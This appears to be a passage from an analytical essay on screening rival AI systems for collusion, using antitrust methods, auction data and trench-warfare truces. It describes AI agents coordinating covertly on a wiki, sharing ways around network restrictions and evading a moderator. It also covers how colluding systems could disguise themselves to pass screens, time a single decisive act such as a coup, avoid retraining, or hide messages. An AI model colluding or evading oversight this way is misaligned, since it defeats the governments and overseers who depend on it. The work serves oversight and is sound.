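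In a simple version for the patrols, the measure starts at 1, and each day the overseers multiply it by how much more likely that day's patrol would be under a truce than under honest play. If a truce would lower A's average from 60 to 57, a patrol of 50 multiplies the measure by 1.19 and a patrol of 65 by 0.87. If A is honest, the measure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the overseers look. If the truce is real, it typically reaches 20 after about 100 days. To reduce the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the overseers would have to wait until the measure reaches 1,000, which typically takes about 220 days under a truce.

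These corrections deal only with chance. If two honest systems are linked because they share a model or data source, more testing will confirm the link.

### Systems built on the same model

The most direct evidence of how much a shared base model matters comes from the bidding experiment by Xu and colleagues, which covered 20 models from 19 developers. These are the average correlations of residuals at all five temperatures, under the most detailed regression:

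| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

Only the interval at 0.3 excludes zero, so the evidence for a link is weaker at the other settings. There is better evidence that the link weakens as the temperature rises. When the researchers shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's results, a trend this strong was rare (p = 0.002). Raising the temperature also increased the spread of the bids from 10.1 to 18.1, and a government might not want its patrols to become that much more erratic just to make an audit easier.

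Even a correlation as small as 0.053 would cause a test that assumes independence to flag about 12% of honest pairs over 200 days, instead of the intended 5%. The correlation varied between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17. At 0.17, the test would flag about two-thirds of honest pairs. Most developers contributed only three pairs of agents on the same model, so chance probably explains some of this variation.

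The experiment may not represent the systems a state would deploy. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The agents also saw identical orders, whereas two navies have different ships and sensors.

Shared models also weaken an argument that investigators have used to distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. Banks used to submit daily estimates of their borrowing costs, which determined an interest rate called LIBOR. For about a year from August 2006, the estimates were almost identical, and they sometimes changed overnight from one common figure to another. The OECD describes research that took this as a sign of explicit coordination, because the estimates were sealed and the banks could not have been reacting to each other's new figures. But two copies of one AI model at a temperature of zero might make the same change on the same morning without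 any contact, if they received the same news.

### Shared data and the same events

Models from different developers can also make similar judgements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Suggested explanations include overlapping training data and similar methods of training from human feedback.

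Part of that correlation is automatic. A forecaster's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half of the answers are yes, and two forecasters choose numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors will have a correlation of about 0.92. Bidding has no right answer of this kind, and Xu and colleagues give this as the reason they found almost no link between different models.

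Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that how much agreement between models is surprising depends on what the analyst expects. They examined 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models seemed strongly correlated when the analysis accounted only for each model's accuracy. But two models may both miss a question simply because it is hard. When the analysis also accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

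This adjustment can go too far. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model of conditions can explain away any agreement. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the analysis treated mistakes they all made as a sign that the question was hard. The link became visible when the researchers added models from other developers that answered the same questions correctly.

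The same thing could happen with patrols. If A and B share a base model that is too cautious in fog, and the auditor learns what is normal in fog only from them, their shared caution will look like a reasonable response to the weather. The auditor should therefore estimate normal behaviour from several unrelated models.

An auditor can also easily make the opposite mistake, without noticing, of leaving out information that both sides used. If both navies rely on the same weather forecast but the auditor's regression uses the weather that actually occurred, their systems will depart from the auditor's predictions together whenever the forecast is wrong.

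Tacit restraint could produce more flags than any of these causes. Tacit coordination is usually legal, so the OECD treats detecting it as a kind of false positive, one that screens can hardly avoid. Suppose that in a contest, 1% of 10,000 pairs collude explicitly, 20% have fallen into tacit restraint and the rest compete. A test that flags 80% of the first two groups and only 0.1% of the rest would flag 80 explicit colluders, 1,600 tacit pairs and about 8 competing ones. Fewer than 5% of the flagged pairs would have a secret agreement.

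### Honest dependence in a real auction

Xu and colleagues also measured how closely bidders move together in a real market on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows one block at a time. Firms called builders assemble the blocks and bid to have theirs used. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids. These builders were not language models, so the results show how a screen can fail in a market but are not direct evidence about AI agents.

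The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of builders' residuals. Among pairs that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, 5% had a correlation above 0.91. When they shuffled the residuals to destroy any real link, the cutoff for the top 5% fell to 0.05.

Many of the linked builders belonged to the same operator, which the market allows. One operator ran six of them. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs known to share an operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had a correlation above 0.81. They then removed pairs that submitted bids at almost the same time, which they assumed shared equipment, and the correlation exceeded by 5% of pairs fell to 0.50. A screen that flagged no more than 5% of these apparently legitimate pairs would therefore need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. With 20,000 shared auctions, a test based on the assumption that honest bidders are independent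 would have a threshold of about 0.03, even after correcting for the number of pairs.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. A longer log gives a more accurate estimate of each pair's correlation, but it does not change how closely the pair is really linked. The effect on a threshold can be seen by supposing that honest pairs of navies have true correlations that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.10. These are the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5%, counting only unusually high correlations:

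| Days in the log | If all honest pairs are independent | If their true correlations vary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The threshold in the middle column keeps falling because chance is the only source of error. The threshold in the last column cannot fall below about 0.16, because 5% of honest pairs really are linked at least that strongly.

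Xu and colleagues checked this on 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions. They increased the number of auctions in the calculation from 100 to 3,000 for the same pairs. The correlation that 5% of shuffled pairs exceeded fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the correlation that 5% of real pairs exceeded fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Adjusting for hidden common factors did not help much either. After they removed the five strongest patterns the builders shared, 5% of pairs still had correlations above 0.83.

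A high threshold lets some collusion go undetected. In a simulation based on the auction data, five builders who colluded without exceeding the threshold of 0.50 could take about 4.6% of the sellers' revenue.

These thresholds may be too high because some of the remaining builders could have been colluding. Nobody has shown that they were honest, and Xu and colleagues describe the pairs as lawful or unattributed. The lower figure could also be too low if some builders that bid at the same time were genuine competitors. An overseer of AI systems should measure honest dependence in those systems instead of using a figure from this auction. If bidding agents are a guide, the threshold might be much lower for rivals on different base models.

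### Counting independent decision-makers

Some pairs of builders had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other. A screen for collusion would flag them first, yet each pair belonged to one operator. The OECD similarly warns that two sister companies can look like a cartel to an authority that does not know who owns them. Xu and colleagues conclude that bidding data cannot distinguish a conspiracy from one operator using several names. They propose asking how many independent decision-makers the market contains.

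The study used the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated the highest bids were among bidders. The index is the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares, where a bidder's share is the fraction of the time it had the highest bid. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal competitors. For example, ten bidders with equal shares give an index of 0.1, and 1 divided by 0.1 is 10.

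| How the researchers grouped the bidders | Groups | Index | Equivalent equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 4 |

Correlating residuals worked well for finding builders with the same operator, with an AUROC of 0.95. However, the 24 known pairs came from only six operators, so the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 0.99. At one setting, the method wrongly split one operator's five names into separate groups and combined two operators that the labels listed as different. All the counting results come from a single day.

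Two hostile states could count how often their AI systems make the same choices, without accusing anyone of collusion. If both systems run on one base model and make nearly the same choices, they are less independent than each government thinks, whether or not they have an agreement. Either government could reduce the dependence by switching to a different model. The count would not show whether the dependence harms either side, and it would miss collusion between independent systems.

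### The wiki: a false result about real coordination

The analysis of a German-language wiki that thousands of AI agents used as a message board shows how a statistical test can mislead even when coordination is well documented. The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. From the second question onwards, they sometimes had about a minute to answer, so other agents' answers were useful. According to collusion.wiki, the agents first wrote to the site on 24 May 2026 and began to message each other openly on 16 June. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their network restrictions. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The activity almost stopped on 22 June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that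 OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate.

Murtuza's first test, which already excluded pairs of edits by the same agent, gave a p-value of about 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. This looked like strong evidence for something already known to be true, so a careless analyst would have had no reason to doubt it.

The corrected test used 27,162 pairs of edits made within a day of each other on the same page. The two edits came from different agents in 88.6% of the pairs, a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001). In other words, the same agent often made several edits in a row, mostly while building long pages of links. The result was the same whether the analysis included every agent or only the more active ones.

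Other evidence in the same data shows that coordination was common. Murtuza found 4,320 edits that passed information between agents, almost a third of the total. Another 62 edits, made by 53 different agents, restored pages the moderator had deleted. The timing test detected none of this because it measured only whether agents edited the same page close together in time. The agents could coordinate by leaving messages for others to read later, and these messages were mixed with many ordinary edits.

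An early search for messages used general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 edits. The agents used words such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and searching for these raised the count to 4,320. Murtuza checked 132 of the matches by hand and found relevant terms in all of them.

The choice of pages also mattered. Adding eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and raised the share of pairs by different agents to 95%. Most visitors edit such pages whether or not they are coordinating. A patrol log could have the same problem if it included a busy strait that every fleet must cross.

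The wiki agents were not rivals, but the same mistakes could happen with logs from rival systems. To guard against them, an auditor could randomly assign the agents' names to the edits before any other step, so that the data contain no coordination, then run the whole analysis and repeat this many times. A sound test should flag about 5% of these artificial records. Murtuza's first program would have flagged all of them, because it would again have discarded every pair by a single agent.

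### Setting a threshold from honest records

Artificial data can expose a broken program, but a realistic threshold requires records from systems known to be honest. For patrols, these could come from practice contests in which A faces an opponent that cannot collude. The overseers calculate the test statistic for each contest. With 199 contests and a target of 5%, they use the 190th-lowest value as the threshold, and the next honest contest then has a 5% chance of exceeding it. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 contests.

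This guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the scores, but only if the new contest resembles the practice ones. If a stormy winter lowered the average of honest patrols from 60 to 59 and the overseers did not adjust for it, the false-positive rate of the original patrol test would rise from 5% to 32%.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found even larger failures in detectors that read the internal activity of AI models. In one test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents instead of instructing them to collude. At a threshold that had allowed 1% false alarms in the main experiment, the detector flagged every collusive group, but also 21% of honest groups in one comparison and 28% in another. If 1% of groups were colluding and the false alarm rate was 28%, only about 3% of flagged groups would be colluding.

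The detector still ranked colluding agents above honest ones almost perfectly, so the main problem was the threshold. The researchers recommend resetting it with honest records from the new setting, which requires no examples of collusion. Resetting also helped when the wording of the agents' instructions changed. With a threshold set on a wording the detector had not seen in training, the false-positive rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%. Overseers of patrol systems should likewise repeat the practice contests after a model update, a change of orders or an unusual season.

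A more basic difficulty is knowing whether the reference records are honest. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations*, lists an untainted benchmark among the requirements for a good screen. Old logs from the real contest are a risky benchmark because they may contain undetected collusion. Suppose 10% of the supposedly honest records come from secret colluders, and these have the highest scores. A threshold set to flag the top 5% of records would fall in the middle of the colluders' scores, so the test would miss about half of similar colluders in the future.

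### Choosing between false alarms and missed collusion

The conventional 5% threshold does not reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If a test misses a truce between rival systems, a state could be poorly defended for years. A false alarm could mean a few hours of checking, or it could lead a government to shut down a working defence system during a crisis.

To minimise the expected cost, the overseers should flag a system when

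likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the record is under collusion as under honest play. If 1% of systems collude, and flagging an honest system is as bad as missing a colluding one, the ratio must be at least 99 to justify a flag. If missing a colluding system is instead 50 times as bad, a ratio of about 2 is enough.

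In the patrol example, suppose an honest A averages 60 and a colluding A averages 57. The standard deviation of a day's patrol is 12, the log covers 200 days and 1% of systems collude. The best thresholds would be:

| Relative cost | Flag if the average is below | False-positive rate | Power | Flagged systems that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 50 times as much | 58.3 | 2.5% | 94% | 28% |
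| Both cost the same | 57.4 | 0.11% | 68% | 86% |
| A false alarm costs 10 times as much | 56.8 | 0.01% | 43% | 98% |

When missing collusion would do great harm, it can be right to use a test whose flags are mostly false. If a flag leads to something drastic, a test with fewer false flags can be better, even if it misses more collusion. These calculations require a guess about how common collusion is and how strongly it affects the patrols, so the overseers should check whether their choice of test changes much under other plausible guesses.

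### What a flag should trigger

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next, so overseers can use different thresholds for different purposes. A low threshold could trigger a simple internal check, while a public accusation would require much stronger evidence. Suppose overseers use the first threshold in the table and then give every flagged system a second test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests make independent errors, about 75 colluding systems and 12 honest ones out of 10,000 would fail both. The share of flagged systems that are colluding would rise from 28% after the first test to 86% after the second.

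European competition law similarly distinguishes grounds for an inspection from proof of guilt. Arve and colleagues argue that two screens pointing to collusion should give an authority the "reasonable grounds" it needs for a surprise inspection. Finding the firms guilty requires evidence that they communicated. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the European Court of Justice held that similar behaviour proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

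South Korea's competition authority uses its screen to pick out public tenders for its staff to examine. The screen scores tenders automatically and, according to the OECD, flags more than 80 cases a month. In one case, investigators followed up high scores on contracts to extend a Seoul subway line. They found that the six winning firms had won 27 of 33 local railway tenders in about two years, and that some losing bidders lacked the experience to do the work. The authority then searched the firms and seized incriminating documents.

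When a patrol system is flagged, the overseers should start with private steps that take little effort. They should check the log for errors, updates and changes of orders, then see whether an unrelated fleet behaved the same way. They could also repeat the original test on data from the next 200 days. An honest system that failed by chance would have only a 5% chance of failing again, but one that failed because it shares a base model with its rival would probably fail again, so a second failure does not rule out an innocent cause.

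A's government could next run Denamganaï's replay test on B's messages. A positive result would be a strong reason to inspect A's private instructions and memory. A negative result should not clear A, since the test misses collusion that needs no private code. During the investigation, the government could require human approval for A's most important decisions. That would limit the damage if A were colluding and keep the sea defended if it were not.

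## Colluders who adapt to the screen

Colluders who know how a screen works can change their behaviour to pass it. The main argument for screening anyway is that they usually have to give something up to pass. A cartel that lowers its prices to look honest earns less, so it has to weigh profit against the risk of detection. Harrington concludes that a smart cartel may weaken a test without making it useless.

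### What it costs to pass a test

Colluders can pass some tests without giving up any profit. Firms that add 10% to their honest bids still pass an independence test, and a seller can pass a regret audit by acting as though its costs were higher. Harrington describes a model by the economist Chantale LaCasse in which bidders decide whether to collude and an authority decides whether to investigate. The colluders choose their losing bids so that only the winning bid, which determines their profit, helps the authority judge whether a cartel exists.

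Passing other tests costs colluders profit. The dairies that bid less for distant school districts than for nearby ones could have hidden this pattern by charging less where they were colluding, which would have reduced their profit on each contract, or by charging more where they were competing, which would have lost them contracts. A new cartel also gives up profit while it gradually raises its prices. Harrington thinks this early phase may be the best time to catch a cartel, because its prices start far below the level it wants.

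A cartel must also stop its members from cheating, which can make it harder to look honest. In another model Harrington describes, a cartel of buyers has its chosen winner bid high enough that no other member is tempted to outbid it. A second member must then bid just below the winner to keep the winner from lowering its bid. Auditors can look for this cluster of bids. Price wars that punish cheating can also produce structural breaks.

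The patrol example shows how much a screen can limit colluders even when it isn't certain to catch them. The overseers flag A if its average over 200 days falls below 58.6.

| A's true average | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 5% |
| 59.5 | 14% |
| 59 | 32% |
| 58 | 76% |
| 57 | 97% |

Suppose A and B want to cut their patrols from 60 to 20, but A will accept at most a one-in-three chance of being flagged. A can then cut its average by only about one point, so the screen prevents nearly all of the reduction the two systems wanted from their truce.

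### When the gain comes from one decisive act

This argument assumes that colluders want a steady gain. Two AI systems might instead want to act together once, for example by leaving the sea unpatrolled on the day of a coup. If A patrols honestly for 199 days and keeps every ship in port on the 200th, its expected average is 59.7. The chance of a flag rises only from 5% to about 10%, and any flag would come after the damage was done.

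Such systems also give up little by disguising their collusion. Suppose each unit by which they reduce their patrols is worth one point a day to them. Over 200 days, a full truce would be worth 8,000 points, while a cut small enough to be fairly safe would be worth only 200. If they also expect 1,000,000 points from a joint act at the end, the 7,800 points they lose are less than 1% of the total.

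Having to disguise themselves therefore deters only colluders who want what they must give up to pass the screen. The screen is still somewhat useful against the others, since both governments get honest patrols until the day the systems act. Waiting is also risky for the systems, because either government might retrain or replace its system first.

A single decisive act is harder to coordinate tacitly than a truce. A tacit truce depends on the threat of later punishment, and after a decisive act there may be no chance to punish anyone. The systems would probably need a secret agreement or a shared goal, so overseers should rely more on replay tests and inspections of private instructions. Overseers should also limit what a system can do without human approval, because logs of routine behavior are weak evidence of how it will act in an exceptional situation.

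### How a badly chosen test can help colluders

A screen can make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models this risk with firms that bid for a contract in every period. The lowest bid wins, and all bids then become public. The regulator commits to a test, a date for running it and the number of recent periods it will cover. On that date, the regulator investigates every firm that fails, and an investigation brings an expected penalty. The firms know all this when they bid.

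Suppose two firms can do the work at no cost, and the buyer will pay at most 1. If both bid 1, each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.5 per period. A firm that bids slightly less earns almost 1 once, after which competition drives the price down to 0. If each firm values the next period's profit at 40% of this period's, colluding forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. A firm can earn more than that by cheating, so the cartel cannot last.

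Suppose the regulator announces that it will investigate both firms if the winning bid shifts to a new level more than 0.1 from the old one. The firms can agree to bid 1 and to drop to 0 if either cheats. That drop would be a structural break and expose both firms to the penalty, so neither cheats if the penalty is large enough. On the day of the test, both bid 0.9, so that any lower bid would make the fall from 1 greater than 0.1. The test thus makes a stable cartel possible, and the regulator finds no break.

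The same thing could happen if two governments announced that they would retrain both systems after any abrupt change in patrols. Systems trying to avoid retraining could each hold the other to a truce by threatening to return to heavy patrols. To reduce this danger, the governments could treat such a change only as a reason to investigate, and promise not to penalise a system for returning to honest patrols.

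### Tests that an honest player can always pass

Ortner and colleagues recommend safe tests, which avoid this problem. A test is safe if any firm that competes throughout the review period passes with probability approaching one as the data grow. This must hold in every market the regulator considers possible, even if all the firm's rivals are colluding. A firm competes if each of its bids earns as much as possible in that auction, given how the others bid.

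Under a safe test, a firm that leaves a cartel can protect itself by competing throughout the review period. It will almost certainly pass, whatever its former partners do, so they cannot use the threat of an investigation to stop it from leaving. Leaving is therefore about as attractive as it would be without a regulator. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the review period and the time before it grow long, a safe test makes no new collusion possible.

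The firm must be able to pass the test by changing its behavior, so the length of the review period matters. Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025), in the *Online Appendix* to a later version of the paper, note that the test may use the whole record if it gives increasing weight to recent periods. For AI systems, this suggests that old moves should not count against a system forever. If A could fail the test for past restraint however it behaved later, it would have less reason to abandon the truce.

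One safe test looks for firms that lose narrowly too often. An honest firm in this position could win many more contracts by bidding slightly less. Preparing a bid costs money, so the firm bids only if its expected profit at least covers that cost. From this, Ortner and colleagues derive a limit on how often an honest firm should narrowly lose:

share of bids that lose by less than Δ ≤ Δ / κ

Here κ is the lowest plausible cost of preparing a bid, and both κ and Δ are fractions of the maximum price. If κ is 2% and Δ is 0.1%, the limit is 5%. Suppose the regulator allows for chance by flagging only firms above 15%. The probability of flagging an honest firm is then at most 37% after 200 auctions, 5% after 600 and 0.7% after 1,000. The true error rate may be much lower, but guaranteeing a low rate requires data from many auctions.

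Safe tests can also break up existing cartels. Suppose two firms each pay 0.02 to prepare a bid, have no other costs and can collude at a price of 1, so each earns an average of 0.48 per period. The buyer cancels the auction unless both bid. If each firm values the next period's profit at 51.1% of this period's, colluding forever is worth 0.982 and cheating once is worth 0.980, so the cartel barely survives. To pass the test for narrow losses, the firms have to accept a lower price in some auctions. If this reduces future profits by 1%, colluding is worth 0.977, less than cheating, so the firms can no longer sustain a price of 1. A lower price makes collusion even less valuable in earlier periods, and the cartel can collapse completely.

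This works only on cartels that are close to breaking down. More patient firms would accept the lower profit and keep colluding, and AI systems with long planning horizons might behave like them. Ortner and colleagues also prove that cartels that survive a safe test adapt until they nearly always pass. Overseers therefore cannot judge such a screen by how many colluders it flags, since it may limit the harm colluders do even when it flags nobody.

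Several familiar tests are not safe, according to Ortner and colleagues.

| Test | Is it safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent residuals | Yes, if honest firms' costs are independent | A firm that communicates with nobody sets its bids independently |
| Exchangeability | No | Two colluders can respond to conditions in opposite ways, so no third firm can match both |
| Structural breaks | No | A cartel's price war can also cause a break in an honest rival's bids |
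| Losing bids that ignore costs | Probably not | An honest firm may respond to the cartel's prices more than to its own costs |

The last test may not be safe, but it is unlikely to strengthen a cartel because a firm can always let its bids follow its costs. The first test would lose its guarantee if honest AI systems were linked through a shared base model.

Safety matters for another reason when the players serve enemy governments. If B's moves could make an honest A fail a test, B's government could use the test to get A shut down. Before adopting a test, A's government should therefore run simulations to check whether a hostile opponent can make an honest A fail.

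### Possible adaptation in Japanese auctions

A cartel that feared detection by a spread screen would avoid near-ties. Ortner and colleagues suggest that this could explain the gap between winning and losing bids in Japan, which they found in about 400 auctions held by the city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. Very few winning bids in those auctions were close to the maximum price.

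A cartel that avoided near-ties would fail the missing-bids test, which is also safe. To pass both tests, it would need some close bids but not too many.

The Tsuchiura evidence is only suggestive. It does not show that the firms knew about any screen, and three of the same researchers have proposed a different explanation, that the gap comes from a mediator helping the cartel coordinate its bids. Mergers provide more direct evidence of adaptation. Research cited by Ortner and colleagues found that deals cluster just below the size that triggers extra scrutiny.

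### What firms did when researchers showed them the evidence

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested how firms react when they learn that a screen has flagged them. They studied construction auctions run by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which holds about 9,000 a year. Each firm submits a price and a proposal, and the ministry scores the proposal for quality. The firm with the highest ratio of quality to price wins, as long as its price does not exceed a secret maximum.

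Honest firms that narrowly lose should resemble those that narrowly win, as in the near-tie test for bid rotation, so here they should ask the same price on average. In a cartel, the chosen winner may have a weak proposal, so members with better proposals must ask a much higher price to be sure of losing. Kawai and Nakabayashi found this pattern at Nippo, a paving company that Japan's competition authority had pursued for rigging motorway contracts. In auctions that Nippo entered before the investigation, narrow losers asked 3.7% more than the winner. Afterwards, the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.2%.

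A second test compares the scores of firms whose prices are nearly equal. Kawai and Nakabayashi applied both tests to more than 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one. They then inspected plots of these firms' bids and kept the 240 with the clearest evidence. They estimate that less than 2% of the 240 were competing honestly.

They sorted the firms into 26 groups that often bid together, matched similar groups in pairs and randomly selected one group from each pair. In February 2019, they posted letters to the 107 firms in the selected groups, while the other 133 firms received nothing. In each letter, they explained the tests, compared the firm's results with Nippo's and listed the auctions those results came from. They also asked whether such screens could help the firm obey competition law. About 32% of the firms replied.

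The price gap in the table is how much more the narrow losers charged than the winner. The score gap is how much higher or lower the firms just above the lowest price scored than the lowest-priced firm.

| | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap, firms that received letters | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Price gap, other firms | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Score gap, firms that received letters | −3.0% | −0.1% |
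| Score gap, other firms | −2.4% | −1.5% |

To see whether chance could explain these changes, Kawai and Nakabayashi compared them with the results of other possible assignments of the letters. Only 4.8% of these assignments gave a relative fall in the price gap at least as large as the real one. About 28% gave a larger change in the score gap. For the two tests together, the figure was 6.4%. This is moderate evidence that the letters changed how firms bid.

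Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the maximum price, and the winners' quality marks did not change significantly. If the cartels had broken up, prices should have fallen and the quality of proposals might have risen. But losing firms bid above the secret maximum more often, which guaranteed that they would lose. Only about 4% of the alternative assignments gave an increase this large in these invalid bids. The ministry gives an invalid bid the lowest quality mark or none, so the bid no longer counts as a near-tie, which leaves less evidence for the first test.

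Kawai and Nakabayashi infer that the firms kept colluding but hid it. The inference is indirect because they did not observe what the firms discussed, but it explains both the better test results and the unchanged prices.

The firms apparently gave up no profit, which counts against the argument that disguising collusion is expensive. Kawai and Nakabayashi reply that the only practical ways for the cartels to pass the test were to cut the winning price or have the losers bid above the maximum. The firms seem to have chosen the second, which is almost the same as having the losers not bid, a well-known sign of collusion. This made them more likely to fail a different screen, which would matter only if someone ran it.

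Publicity might have had a different effect. Dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and banks that manipulated LIBOR changed their behaviour soon after newspapers reported suspicions about them. The letters in Japan brought no publicity and carried no threat of a penalty.

An AI system might also learn to hide its collusion if it found out which statistic had exposed it. Overseers who flag A should therefore keep the details from A while they investigate. They should also be careful about retraining A until it passes the screen, since this could teach A to pass while still colluding. A test not used in the retraining would help them tell whether A had stopped colluding.

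### Secret and published screens

Competition authorities often keep quiet about their screens for fear that cartels will adapt. According to the OECD, even those that announce a screen rarely reveal its methods, how often they use it or how well it works. The field experiment suggests this fear is reasonable, because firms learned from the letters exactly how the test worked.

Harrington points out that even a test that cartels could pass at no cost may keep catching them, because new cartels form all the time and their managers may learn how authorities detect collusion only when they are caught. AI systems may have this information from the start, since a base model may have been trained on descriptions of every published screen. All the systems built on that model would share the information.

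Not every screen needs to be secret. In the model by Ortner and colleagues, a safe test can limit collusion even though the firms know the test and its date. Overseers could publish the tests that colluders can pass only by giving up a lot, and keep secret the ones they can pass with little sacrifice. Publishing matters for the first kind because a test can't deter colluders who don't know about it. Hostile governments running joint tests would have less choice about secrecy, because both would have to agree on the method. Each could still run secret tests on its own system.

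### Making one disguise expose another

If overseers flag any firm that fails either of two safe tests, the combined test is still safe, and colluders have to find behaviour that passes both. It is also safe to flag only firms that fail both a safe test and an unsafe one. For example, overseers could start with a quick check for high prices and run the slower safe test only where prices look suspicious.

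Xu and colleagues estimated how much a second screen could restrict colluders in the Ethereum auction. Colluding builders gain by making similar bids, and a screen that checked only similarity would have to allow correlations of up to about 0.905 to avoid flagging honest builders. The second screen would treat builders as one operator if they bid at almost the same moment, which would lower the limit to about 0.50. Colluders who bid at different times would then have to keep their correlation below that limit, while those who bid together could no longer pass as competitors.

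The table shows how much of the sellers' revenue the colluders could take if they bid at different times.

| Number of colluders | Without the timing screen | With the timing screen | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92% | 0.46% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.34% | 1.81% | 58% |
| 5 | 10.56% | 4.57% | 57% |

These results come from simulated collusion and again assume that builders who bid at the same moment share equipment. If some do not, the timing screen would remove less of the colluders' gain. Even if the assumption is right, colluders keep more than 40% of what they could gain without the screen.

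Buyers can also make it harder for cartel members to check on one another. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly after buyers adopted auctions that scored bids on more than price. Subjective scores seem to have made it harder for the cartel to enforce its agreement, and the pattern did not look like a return to competition. Two governments could try something similar by hiding more of their patrols from each other, but this would make accidents more likely and leave auditors with worse data.

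AI agents that communicate secretly face a similar trade-off. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) explains that agents can make covert coordination harder to detect only by sending less information. Ghanem has proposed an experiment to measure this trade-off but has not yet reported results. The limit would probably hinder systems that must renegotiate a truce every day more than systems that plan a single act.

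### Truces in the trenches

In the First World War, soldiers on opposing sides colluded while their superiors watched. The same units often faced each other for weeks on the Western Front, and many held their fire as long as the enemy did too. They wanted to survive, even though their commanders wanted constant pressure on the enemy. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed these informal truces from diaries, letters and memoirs in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) as cooperation that arises from repeated interaction.

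Headquarters could check whether a unit was firing more easily than whether it was trying to hit anyone. Some units shelled the same place at the same time every day, so the enemy knew when to keep away. Axelrod notes that this routine looked aggressive to the high command but peaceful to the other side. A count of shells would have missed the truce, but a screen that measured variation in times and targets might have found it.

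The soldiers also showed they could retaliate. Snipers demonstrated their accuracy by hitting chosen spots on walls, and some units answered each enemy shell with two or three of their own. Soldiers leaving the front line often explained the arrangement to their replacements. A government that replaces A to end a truce should therefore make sure the new system does not inherit A's memory or notes.

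The truces became much harder to maintain when British commanders began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. A raid produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed, so a unit could not easily fake one. Raids also provoked revenge and destroyed the trust between the two sides. According to Axelrod, the British introduced the raids to show their French allies that they were doing their share of the fighting, not to end the truces.

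The soldiers left daily traces because they gained from their truces every day. Two AI systems waiting for a single decisive act might not leave such traces. If the systems do hold back every day, the raids suggest that overseers should look for results that are hard to fake. Ordering real clashes to test a patrol system would be far too dangerous, but A's government could have its own officers verify how many smugglers or intruders A's ships stopped, instead of counting how many ships A sent to sea.
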